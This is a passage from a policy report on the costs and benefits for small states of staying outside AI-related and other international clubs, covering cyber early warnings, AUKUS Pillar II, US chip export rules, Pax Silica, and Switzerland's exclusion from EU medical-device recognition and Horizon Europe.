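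More often, someone else finds the flaw. That researcher or company checks that it is real and reports it privately to the maker. If many products share the flaw, a coordinator may contact all the makers at once. Finders commonly give the maker up to 90 days before they publish the details. While the maker writes and tests a fix, it may brief a few large customers, security companies or government agencies in confidence. It then releases the fix with a public notice, which national cyber agencies pass on, usually with advice on what to fix first.

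While a developer is still fixing a software flaw, a state outside the cooperation may learn of it later than others do. After the public notice, everyone has the same information, including attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was. From then on, a state's safety depends mostly on how quickly its organisations install the update.

Governments also exchange information that never appears in a public notice, such as who is using a flaw and against whom. They usually label it under the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how widely recipients may share it. A red label restricts a warning to the individuals who received it, while "clear" allows publication. An agency outside a trusted group may never learn that a red warning existed, so the loss from missing such warnings is very hard to measure.

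Early warnings may come through arrangements other than the AI groupings. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell a national response team and ENISA within 24 hours about any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. That team normally informs its counterparts in the other member states where the product is on sale. Estonia and Lithuania therefore have a legal route to early warnings that Switzerland and New Zealand lack, and this route is independent of the Network and Pax Silica. The US government has a separate route, because Anthropic promised in June to give it early threat reports.

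Even the closest allies can be warned of a threat late. The US National Security Agency knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it for spying. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, after the agency lost control of its tool for exploiting the flaw. In May the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The UK's membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance did not protect it from the attack, though installing the March update would have prevented most of the damage.

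### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, while the American order on Anthropic's models was still in force, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). It predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) described it as a call to senior decision-makers around the world. The statement was public, so an official in Norway or Estonia could read it the same day.

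The agencies advised leaders in general terms to assess their risks, get the basics of security right, give their cyber staff enough authority and money, and keep up with new guidance. The statement was a public good, so outsiders lost nothing by not joining it, though they may have lacked access to the intelligence behind it. The agencies presumably had specific reasons for giving a timescale of months, but they have not published them.

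New Zealand, a small Five Eyes member, added information about its own work to the public text. Its National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) reported that the centre was "accessing frontier AI models", working with their providers and talking to companies that had tested the models. The centre did not name the models or say that the alliance had arranged the access. The models can't have included Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic had switched off worldwide. Agencies outside the Five Eyes can approach the same developers, as ENISA did.

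Outsiders could also warn one another. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together. The argument is strongest for information that small states produce themselves. If attackers break into Estonia's tax system, Estonian staff can tell Norway and Switzerland what to look for the same day, without help from a larger ally. But states that all lack early access to a model can't make up for it by pooling what they know.

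States outside an alliance can also get help after an attack. The United States and Spain helped Costa Rica limit the damage after criminals crippled its finance ministry in 2022, although it belonged to no intelligence alliance with them. There is no public case of an outsider suffering an attack that a members-only warning about an AI-discovered flaw would have stopped. Victims and intelligence agencies both have reasons to keep such a case quiet, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

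### What allies share in military AI

Military cooperation is more exclusive than testing or cyber defence. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the AUKUS security partnership in 2021. Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI, uncrewed vehicles and undersea sensors.

The AUKUS partners share data and software as well as plans. In July 2025 they used AI on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft to search for submarines, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II Advanced Capabilities webinar transcript* (2026). The three countries had developed the algorithms together, and the data came from floating listening devices belonging to all of them. The department says the system locates submarines faster than human operators could alone. In the same exercise, staff in Australia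 steered a large uncrewed submarine in British waters, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations look ahead to 2026* (2026). The partners are also building a common test environment for simulating operations.

Little of this helps a country that only reads about it. New Zealand and Norway both fly the P-8A, but a press release doesn't give them the algorithms or the recordings needed to train similar ones. If the Australian aircraft get better software, a New Zealand crew on a joint patrol might have to pass its raw data to an Australian crew and wait for the analysis. More generally, when a small partner's equipment can't exchange data with its allies' systems, its crews must rely on radio calls and liaison officers, which is slower. A commander in a hurry may therefore give the partner a separate, less important task.

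Countries outside AUKUS can join individual projects, as Japan did in a 2025 trial of underwater communications. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* called the decision to invite others premature, because Pillar II had almost no money of its own and little clarity about where investment would go. The partners have since become more specific. In 2026 the UK government announced the first "signature project" in *Cutting edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed*, and it expects the first equipment to enter service in 2027. A country that has stayed out so far has therefore missed mostly experiments, but it could soon miss out on equipment in regular use.

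More than a dozen of NATO's 32 members have fewer than ten million people. The alliance publishes its AI strategy, including principles for responsible use, so Switzerland can adopt the same principles without joining. In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help commanders plan operations and find targets. NATO also runs DIANA, which gives grants and access to test centres to start-ups from member countries, so Swiss start-ups can't apply. But Switzerland and Austria take part in NATO's programme for connecting different countries' command networks, so a non-member can keep some ability to operate with allies without sharing their AI systems.

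### New Zealand's long deliberation over Pillar II

New Zealand has considered joining Pillar II for years without deciding. After a first briefing from Australian officials in February 2024, Judith Collins, then the defence minister, told Breaking Defense there was no guarantee New Zealand would join and "we're not even sure if we will be invited to". Seven months later the government was still exploring the idea and had no formal invitation, according to the NZ Herald's *Aukus marks third birthday, New Zealand continues to deliberate involvement*.

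The New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II update and next steps* (2024) records that officials saw potential benefits for national security and defence. By July 2025 they had met the AUKUS partners twice in Canberra and were trying to narrow a list of possible projects. The ministry's *AUKUS Pillar II* (2025) adds that the government had set aside no money because it had not yet decided whether to take part. The ministry blacked out most of the analysis before releasing this briefing, so its estimate of what New Zealand would lose by staying out is secret.

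There are political reasons for the delay. China, New Zealand's largest trading partner, has warned it against joining, as the public broadcaster RNZ reported. The Labour Party promised in December 2024 to keep New Zealand out of both pillars. In Scoop's *A Labour Government Will Not Join AUKUS*, Labour leader Chris Hipkins linked this promise to the country's nuclear-free policy, although Pillar II involves no nuclear submarines. If a government joined, its successor could withdraw, which might be worse for relations with the partners than never joining.

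The November 2026 election made a quick decision on Pillar II less likely. The governing coalition won 65 seats, one short of a majority (The Jerusalem Post, *New Zealand election final results leave Luxon's coalition one seat short*). Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in office (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). New Zealand therefore ends 2026 still interested in Pillar II but outside it, as it was in 2024.

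Meanwhile, New Zealand is working on other ways to operate with allies. Lee-Frampton (2026) reports in *New Zealand defense minister to help shepherd military integration push with Australia* that defence spending will rise from about 1% of GDP to 2% over seven years. Closer integration with Australia could bring some of the same benefits as Pillar II, since Australia is New Zealand's only formal military ally and an AUKUS member. But Australia would need its AUKUS partners' consent to pass on technology that the three countries developed together. There is no public example of an operation that excluded New Zealand because it lacked Pillar II technology, so the harm is still a prediction, though it becomes more plausible as the equipment enters service.

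### Whether free-riding pays

If so much is available for free, a small state might choose not to join. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser made the classic version of this argument in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), using NATO as their example. Deterrence protects every ally, no matter who pays for it. Each ally therefore buys defence only until its own benefit from one more unit, *b*, equals the unit's cost, *c*, and ignores the benefit to the others. The alliance as a whole would gain from buying more, until the sum of all the members' *b*s equals *c*.

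A large country has more to protect, so it buys more defence. Once it has done so, another unit may be worth less to a small ally than its cost, *c*, leaving the ally no reason to buy any. The theory predicts that the alliance will spend too little in total and that the largest members will pay more than their share. In NATO's figures for 1964, Olson and Zeckhauser found that members with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence.

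Published test methods fit Olson and Zeckhauser's theory well. Suppose a set of tests costs $5 million to build and is worth $50 million to the United States but only $1 million to New Zealand. The United States will build it for its own purposes. Once the methods are public, New Zealand gets its $1 million benefit free, and would have wasted money by building the tests itself. The free riders in the theory were alliance members, but an outsider can do just as well when the methods are on a public website.

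The argument fails for club goods such as unpublished test results, early warnings and jointly developed military software. But joining a group doesn't guarantee access to them.

Free riders also have to accept what others choose to make. None of the three joint exercises included Estonian, Icelandic or Norwegian. The AI judges in the third exercise did worst in three languages that developers have supported poorly, so a test designed for English may not work for an Icelandic ministry that needs it in Icelandic. By contributing, Kenya got its own fraud scenarios into a test used by nine institutes. A country that gains influence or expertise from contributing has a reason to do so even when the result is free to all, which may explain why Singapore, a small state that has helped to lead all three exercises, does far more than the theory predicts.

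Free-riding can damage relations with the countries that pay. *Why a US ‘freeloading’ claim has put the heat on NZ’s independent* (Gillespie, 2026) describes how New Zealand was arguing in June 2026 over an American accusation that it was "freeloading" on defence. That complaint was about military spending, and no government has publicly made a similar one about the use of free AI testing tools, which cost their makers almost nothing to share with one more country.

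## Chips, supply chains and investment

Small states can use published test methods for free, but they have to pay for the chips that run the tests. A government also needs chips to run an open-weight model on its own premises. It can buy them, rent them from a cloud company, or persuade such a company to build a data centre on its territory. Its relations with the United States can affect how easy each option is.

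### How political standing affects computing capacity

Export licences are the most direct link between AI safety cooperation and access to chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the US Commerce Department can require a licence to ship them to a particular country or buyer. Officials mainly worry that the chips will end up in China. According to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, Chinese users got round earlier restrictions by smuggling chips through the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, and by using Chinese-owned data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. A small trading hub can therefore attract suspicion because of what passes through its ports, whatever its own plans for AI.

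A licence allows a sale but doesn't guarantee delivery. When chips are scarce, manufacturers decide whose orders to fill first, and a small state's order is tiny compared with an American cloud company's. Elcano distinguishes between allies, which help build the supply chain, and clients, which only buy from it. It expects both to get chips in normal times, but allies to come first in a crisis. The Pax Silica declaration doesn't contain a rule giving allies priority. Signatories are due to receive a "concierge" service that helps them buy American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, but this service doesn't reserve a share of the chips for them.

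Cloud companies choose sites for data centres mainly by the supply and price of electricity, network connections and the number of customers nearby. They also have to consider whether the US government will let them bring in the chips. A small state can manage without a large data centre of its own by renting computing power abroad, as an Estonian ministry can in Finland. A data centre in Estonia would bring tax revenue and put the equipment under Estonian law, but the American supplier would still have to follow US export rules.

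Public finance, such as a loan guarantee or a grant, can make a doubtful project attractive to private investors. Elcano predicts that countries outside Pax Silica will miss out on preferential access to this capital. But signing doesn't open every programme to a country's companies. The Atlantic Council found that foreign firms appeared ineligible to join the consortia in the American AI Export Program, which sells packages of American chips, models and services abroad.

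### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration tried to set each country's access to advanced chips by formula. A week before leaving office in January 2025, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners formed the first group and could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. This group included five small states: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway. China, Russia and about twenty other countries, most of them under American arms embargoes, could buy almost nothing.

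More than a hundred countries fell between these extremes and faced a numerical cap. They included Singapore, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members, among them Austria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Slovenia. Finland and Estonia ended up in different groups, though both belong to the EU and NATO. The Atlantic Council reports that Singapore, India and the UAE objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the most advanced technology.

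The cap limited each country in the middle group to 790 million units of "total processing performance" from 2025 to the end of 2027. To find a chip's score, officials multiply the trillions of operations it performs per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip at the time, performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

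790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips

Because the cap limited total processing performance, newer chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 36,000 on that measure, so the cap would have allowed only about 22,000 of them.

There were several ways to exceed the cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year didn't count towards it. A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Approved cloud companies from the first group had separate limits and could place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one middle-group country. A company with a million chips could therefore have put 70,000 in Estonia, more than the whole national cap. For a small state, a good relationship with one large cloud company might have brought in more chips than the national allowance.

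### What the cap would have meant for Estonia

Estonia has about 1.4 million people. At roughly $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s would have cost $1.5 billion, or more than 3% of the country's annual economic output, not including the data centre to hold them. With servers and cooling, each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, so all 50,000 would need 75 megawatts, around 8% of Estonia's average electricity demand.

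Safety testing needs far fewer chips than the cap allowed. The Network's members tested Llama 3.1 405B in their first joint exercise, and a compressed version of that model fits on one server with eight H100s. Estonia could have bought 6,000 such servers without reaching the cap, and a small testing team might need only a few.

The cap could have hurt a small state that wanted to host very large data centres for customers elsewhere. A company choosing between Finland and Estonia would have had one more reason to choose Finland, even if the company never came close to the limit. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. No small state ever reached its cap, so the losses from the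 rule were only predicted.

### US chip rules since the withdrawal

The withdrawal left in place the controls that the United States introduced in 2022 and expanded in 2023. These require a licence to send advanced AI chips to more than 40 countries, including China, Russia and much of the Middle East and Central Asia. They also cover companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned data centre in Singapore therefore needs a licence that its Singaporean competitor doesn't.

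At the start of 2026, the country list included Qatar, Bahrain, Armenia, Georgia and Moldova, but not Singapore, New Zealand or most small European states. The list is older than Pax Silica and uses different criteria. Buyers in Qatar needed a licence even though Qatar had signed the Pax Silica declaration, while ordinary buyers in Switzerland, which had not signed, did not need one. The Commerce Department promised a replacement for the diffusion rule and can amend its lists by notice, so buyers have to check the current version before each order.

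American policy towards China has meanwhile become less strict. In December 2025 the US government authorised sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Elcano interprets this as a decision to let China buy chips that American companies have already surpassed, while keeping the country six to 18 months behind. If that policy lasts, friendly outsiders should have little trouble buying chips of the same generation, though they have more reason to worry about access to the newest ones.

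### What Pax Silica has delivered

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, has said private companies should run its projects because governments would be less efficient. In the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), a transcript of a public discussion in January, he also said members were discussing preferential access to one another's markets, beginning with minerals. In June he told the news agency IANS that "we want tangible projects" and listed three, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). The table also includes the two investment schemes from March.

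| Project | Intended beneficiary | What officials announced | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Pass | Panama first, then other shipping countries | $50 million | Applications closed in August; no award found by 17 November |
| Pax Silica Fund | Minerals, manufacturing and chip projects | $250 million in US foreign assistance | No public record of how much has been spent |
| Investor consortium | Companies in the AI supply chain | Money from private and state-owned investors | No major investment confirmed |
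| Economic security zone | The Philippines | An industrial site of about 4,000 acres | Company partnerships not final; large protests |
| Foundry School | Universities in member countries | A manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University | Launched in June; wider sharing planned |

Panama is the only small state with its own project on this list. The project, Pax Pass, would combine cargo lists, customs declarations and shipping records, use AI to estimate each shipment's risk, and let approved shipments of chips and other valuable AI equipment through faster. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* describes it as a service for member countries that ship through Panama, so exporters elsewhere would get much of the benefit.

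The $50 million was still only an offer in November. The State Department had opened a competition on 12 August and given applicants eight days to apply. Bureaucracy Times found that the public notice allowed up to three awards of at most $50 million each, but listed the programme's total funding as $0. The department told applicants that the $50 million would cover both the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries. Panama may therefore receive less than $50 million, probably as a working system built by the winning bidder. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a recipient, but warned that there may be one its search of public records missed.

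The $250 million fund is at an even earlier stage. The State Department announced in March that it intended to provide the money and would work with Congress to allocate it. The investor consortium is supposed to add much larger sums. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists SoftBank of Japan, Mubadala of the UAE and Singapore's state-owned Temasek as proposed investors. For Singapore, then, this part of Pax Silica is a chance to invest its own money abroad rather than a source of aid.

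The Philippine zone is the largest and most controversial project. Bean gives its size as 40,000 acres, but *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) compares it to 3,000 football fields, which is about 4,000 acres. Tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against it in November. The Philippines is too populous to count as a small state, but a small country would find a site of that size even harder to accommodate.

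None of this shows that Panama got its project because of its membership. Panama joined in the same week that Helberg promoted the package, and Bean says Panama was chosen for its canal and its closeness to the United States. The second phase may also include Indonesia, which had not signed the declaration. Finland, Norway and Costa Rica have signed, but none of the five projects is specifically for them.

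### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments, including the United States, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Headlines gave different numbers because some counted only America's partners, while others named India separately and then counted eight more. The State Department's list, reproduced in *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026), has the same ten names as the caption to the department's photograph in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

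More governments may have signed since. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), cited a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week. This does not confirm that they signed, and Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories in an article published on 3 December.

In January Helberg had said that members first needed a shared idea of what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, so that none would discover that a foreign military owned a partner's main port. The San Francisco signatories agreed on broad definitions of both. Sensitive technology includes goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing equipment whose theft could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and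 the digital platforms that manage them. They also called for stronger enforcement of each country's rules for protecting both.

The five working groups are meant to turn this into practical cooperation. The supply-chain group would cover everything from minerals to finished AI services. The hubs group would deal with "safe harbours" and secure sites for industry and shipping. The security group would also work on keeping AI technology running during disruptions.

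So far these groups are only proposals and have published no results. According to ifeng, the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. The declaration has therefore not reduced access to chips for small states outside the ten. Those states could lose influence if the groups later agree on, for example, which port equipment is safe, because they might then have to follow rules they had no part in writing to ship AI hardware to members.

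Some European governments were uneasy about the text before the signing. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported complaints about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence", and the risk to the EU's freedom to regulate.

### Whether the critics are right

Critics have called Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States. Elcano thinks it introduced no new chip policy and mainly gave a grander name to what the US government was already doing. France described it as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, while the European Commission expected it to create openings for European companies.

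Bean accepts that Pax Silica has few tangible results but calls it the "best-placed" initiative of its kind. He argues that no country can secure the whole supply chain alone, and that a loose structure lets the United States make a separate arrangement with each partner based on what it can contribute. Helberg said in January that the members together had about 76% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity. A forum that brings those producers together could be useful even without a treaty.

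But Bean is asking which forum best supports American technological leadership, while a small state needs to know whether signing will get it chips or investment that it couldn't otherwise obtain. So far, the critics have the stronger case on that question. Estonia or Costa Rica could not sue under a non-binding declaration if an American company delivered its chips late, and most of the promised money has yet to appear. Bean himself wanted to see investment announcements, mineral purchase agreements or construction by the first anniversary in December 2026. In mid-November, the public record consisted mostly of declarations and plans.

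Pax Silica's lack of focus also helps small states, because it gives them many ways to be useful. The Atlantic Council observes that members seem to have been chosen for particular capabilities, such as Qatar's energy and capital or Singapore's role as a hub for trade and technology companies. A small state may get a good bilateral arrangement if it has one valuable specialty, but otherwise it may get little more than a place at meetings.

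Joining Pax Silica can't remove the supply chain's main weakness, which is its dependence on China. China refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, by Elcano's figures, and some dependence on it will last for at least a decade. According to the Atlantic Council, Australia and India together can't meet Pax Silica's mineral needs. If China cut off those materials, members and outsiders would both face shortages.

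### Whether outsiders have been refused

There is no documented case of a seller, investor or government refusing a small state chips or investment because it was outside Pax Silica. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to a company in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia. The UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration two months later, but Saudi Arabia was not among the 24 signatories in June 2026. The approvals show that a country can obtain a large allocation by negotiating directly with Washington, but they came before Pax Silica existed, so they don't show how officials treat outsiders now.

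Countries that control an essential part of the chip supply chain have also been able to wait. The Netherlands, whose company ASML is the dominant maker of the machines that print advanced chips, stayed out until June despite repeated American invitations. Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures most of the world's leading chips, took part without signing. Few small states have this leverage, so most could fare worse as outsiders.

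A crisis would be a better test, since that is when Elcano expects clients to lose priority. During the Iran war in 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for several weeks. There is no public account of chip makers serving Pax Silica members before outsiders as a result, although this was a shipping crisis rather than a worldwide chip shortage. Qatar had already signed the Pax Silica declaration, but its ports lie inside the strait and membership couldn't keep the route open.

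Refusals are also hard to observe. Companies rarely publicise a rejected licence, and an investor who never considers Moldova leaves no record. The absence of known cases suggests that outright exclusion is uncommon, but it is weak evidence about how much investment went elsewhere.

### Chinese chips as an alternative

A country that couldn't get enough American chips could turn to China. Elcano expects many countries outside the American-led grouping to do so and to adapt their systems to Chinese hardware, which would give China lasting influence over them. Leading Chinese chips perform fewer calculations per second than the best American ones and have less high-speed memory. Less memory per chip means engineers have to split a large model across more chips, which takes more electricity and more work. A government testing team could often accept these drawbacks, because a slower test can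 still produce the same result.

Supply is a bigger obstacle. In June 2025 Kessler, head of the American export-control bureau, estimated that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. Production may have grown since, but a small foreign customer would still compete for them with China's own AI companies.

The United States has also tried to discourage buyers of Chinese chips. On the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement within about a day. Malaysia has around 34 million people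 and a large electronics industry, so a small state would probably find American pressure at least as hard to resist.

Relying on Chinese chips also carries political risks. In 2023 China imposed export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and it could restrict finished processors in the same way. Switzerland and Estonia can buy American chips without a special licence, so Chinese hardware is mainly a fallback for them. Chinese hardware matters more to states such as Georgia and Moldova, whose buyers need American permission and whose governments have less to offer the United States in return.

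## What exclusion from other international clubs has cost

No one has yet measured what a small state loses by staying outside the Network or Pax Silica, because both are too young. The effects of exclusion from older international clubs are better documented. In 2021 the EU stopped recognising Swiss approvals of medical devices and excluded Switzerland from parts of its research programme. In 1985 the United States cut off most military cooperation with New Zealand. Both countries had been insiders, so researchers can compare their positions before and after.

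### Swiss medical devices

A company must prove that its pacemakers meet the safety rules of each country where it sells them. Under a mutual recognition agreement between Switzerland and the EU, one assessment counts in both markets. The Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) reports that the agreement covers 20 product sectors, which account for 76% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU.

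Switzerland's agreement with the EU needs an update whenever the rules change. Stricter EU rules on medical devices took effect on 26 May 2021, and Switzerland introduced equivalent rules the same day. The EU still refused to update that part of the agreement because of a wider dispute about how EU law should apply to Switzerland. It has treated Switzerland as an outside country for medical devices ever since, and for laboratory diagnostics since May 2022, according to the Federal Office of Public Health's *Medical devices legislation*.

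Swiss manufacturers can still export to the EU, but each must appoint a representative there and print the representative's details on its labels. Companies that had used the Swiss certification body also needed a new certificate from an EU one. On the day of the change, the trade association Swiss Medtech forecast that these requirements would cost the industry 114 million Swiss francs at first and 75 million a year afterwards. A franc is worth somewhat more than a US dollar.

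Three years later, the Swiss government commissioned a study of the actual costs. For *Vertiefungsstudie MRA Fallbeispiel Medizinprodukte*, Eichler, Apreda and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 manufacturers and 12 importers and dealers. They asked each company to separate the costs of lost recognition from those of the stricter safety rules, then scaled up the answers to the whole industry. The table compares their results with the forecast and also lists the costs to Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator.

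| Who pays | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, as Swiss Medtech forecast in 2021 | CHF 114 million | CHF 75 million |
| Manufacturers, as Eichler and colleagues estimated in 2025 | CHF 31.5 million | CHF 7.5 million |
| Importers and dealers, same study | CHF 39 million | CHF 21 million |
| Swissmedic, same study | CHF 6 million | CHF 4.6 million |

The yearly cost to manufacturers was a tenth of the forecast. Swiss Medtech had advised its members two years earlier to prepare for the loss, and their preparation probably lowered the cost. Most manufacturers already used an EU certification body, so only about 50 of roughly 500 had to switch. The association may also have had a reason to forecast a high cost, because in 2021 it was still trying to persuade both governments to save the agreement.

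The later figures are rough too. Fewer than one in five of the companies the researchers approached agreed to an interview. The estimate leaves out lost sales and one manufacturer's unusually high bill for changing its certification body. Swiss Medtech has since put the total cost at CHF 300 million a year, according to The Swiss Times' *Swiss Trade Barriers Costing Millions*. That is about ten times what Eichler and colleagues found for manufacturers and importers together.

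Importers bear most of the yearly cost in the study, partly because Switzerland required foreign manufacturers to appoint a Swiss representative. It did so because Swissmedic could no longer ask EU authorities to follow up a suspect product. But Switzerland continued to accept EU safety certificates without asking for anything in return, which spared importers a second assessment and helped keep products on the Swiss market.

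Adding the regulator's costs brings the yearly total to about CHF 33 million, or less than CHF 4 per Swiss resident, but the burden on some companies was much heavier. Manufacturers with fewer than 50 staff paid around 1% of their EU sales every year, more than twenty times the share that companies with over 250 staff paid. Appointing a representative costs a small company almost as much as a large one, so it takes up a larger share of the small company's sales.

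About two-thirds of the 14 manufacturers interviewed exported as much to the EU as before. Three temporarily lost 5% to 25% of their yearly revenue while they changed certification bodies. Another lost a whole group of customers because its deliveries slowed, and its revenue fell permanently by about 20%. Two moved production or distribution to the EU, partly because of the lost agreement.

A larger survey, gfs.bern's *Hohe Zustimmung zum Paket EU Schweiz* (2025), had gloomier results. Swiss Medtech commissioned it, and 323 of the association's 823 members responded. Of these, 60% reported fairly or very high extra effort, and 77% thought the loss had weakened Switzerland as a location for the industry. In the interviews by Eichler and colleagues, only four of 14 manufacturers said their own competitiveness had suffered. These results are compatible, because a company can stay competitive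 and still believe that the country has become less attractive.

The industry's total revenue continued to grow, by about 6% a year between 2021 and 2023, according to the SME Portal's *Swiss medtech industry continues to grow* (2024). It might have grown faster with the agreement in place, but nobody knows by how much.

Citeline's *Getting Back On The EU Agenda Is Uppermost For Swiss Medtech Industry* reported that 1,200 fewer companies supplied the Swiss market than before. The stricter safety rules also drove products off the market, and the people Eichler and colleagues interviewed thought those rules had mattered far more than exclusion. Hospitals and dealers could usually find substitutes, and the researchers found no significant harm to patient safety or supply.

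### What the Swiss regulator lost

For an AI safety institute, Swissmedic's experience is a closer parallel than a manufacturer's. Before 2021, Swissmedic belonged to the EU's system for monitoring medical devices already on sale. If a German product seemed dangerous, German authorities could investigate the manufacturer and share what they learned. Swissmedic now has to work through Swiss representatives and importers, and there may be several for one product.

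Switzerland also has no access to Eudamed, the EU's new database of medical devices, which includes information that authorities don't publish or publish only later. It is building its own for CHF 6 million, and manufacturers have to register their products in both. Eichler and colleagues estimate that the extra work takes about 19 full-time staff, each costing CHF 240,000 per year. Swissmedic told them it had no sign so far that unsafe products stayed on sale longer in Switzerland than in the EU, so the country seems to be paying more for roughly the same level of safety as before.

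Switzerland found it harder to replace its lost influence. Swiss officials lost their places in 14 EU working groups that interpret and develop the device rules. Switzerland still tries to keep its own rules equivalent, but it now has to infer the EU's thinking from public documents and follows the EU's changes later. The EU had also represented Swiss views in the international forum of device regulators. Swissmedic joined that forum's working groups on its own in 2021 and became an official observer of its management committee in 2023, though not yet a full member.

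### Swiss research outside Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, with a budget of about €95 billion. Associated countries pay into it, and their researchers can compete for its grants. Talks on the wider EU–Swiss agreement collapsed in May 2021, leaving Switzerland without association. Swissinfo reported that researchers there could still join about two-thirds of the programme, but without EU money.

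The parts that closed, some of them among the most prestigious, included individual grants from the European Research Council, postdoctoral fellowships and a fund for start-ups, according to SERI, the Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation. One round of council grants had opened for applications before the talks failed. Researchers at Swiss institutions who won grants in that round could keep them if they moved to an institution in an eligible country, according to Swissinfo's *Horizon Europe*. Eleven winners at the university ETH Zurich received Swiss government funding instead.

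The Swiss government set aside CHF 2.6 billion to replace EU funding for the 2021–2024 Horizon calls. SERI's *Transitional measures 2021–2024 for the Horizon package* divides this into CHF 1.8 billion for Swiss partners in projects still open to them and CHF 0.8 billion for substitutes for the parts that were closed to them. By October 2025 SERI had approved 2,269 of 2,492 funding applications. It expected later requests to exceed the money available and had begun to rank them.

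The net cost of exclusion to the Swiss budget was much smaller than the CHF 2.6 billion, perhaps little more than the expense of running separate competitions. With association, Switzerland would have paid the EU a contribution, and a similar amount would have come back to Swiss researchers as grants. SERI's *Financial overview* confirms that the government funded the CHF 2.6 billion with money it had earmarked for that contribution.

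The losses that money could not replace are harder to count. A Swiss grant can pay for the same laboratory as a European one, but its winner has competed against fewer people, which may matter to a future employer. Exclusion also made it harder to lead international projects. SERI paid CHF 10,000 towards coordinating a successful application, less than the full cost, according to Euresearch's *Contribution for Coordination in Project Proposals*. To save money, it ended these payments starting with the 2025 calls for proposals. SERI's figures cover spending and approved projects but not how many leading roles Swiss researchers lost.

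### What Switzerland has had to do to return

Research cooperation came back first. Negotiations on a new package of agreements began in March 2024, and that July the European Research Council (ERC, 2024) opened three grant competitions to Swiss institutions as a sign of goodwill. Switzerland signed the agreement on EU programmes in November 2025, with association backdated to the start of that year. SERI's *Q&A on Horizon package* (2025) sets out the new arrangements. Switzerland had gone without full association for four years of a seven-year programme.

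Recognition of medical devices is taking longer. Switzerland and the EU signed the wider package in March 2026, as MedTech Europe's *European and Swiss medtech industry welcomes EU–Switzerland agreement package* (2026) reported. Switzerland must keep its rules in line with EU law in the areas the agreement covers. In return, it can help shape those rules, rejoin market monitoring and take disputes to arbitration. The Swiss Parliament still has to approve the package and decide how to put the agreements to voters, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Rechtliche Aspekte*.

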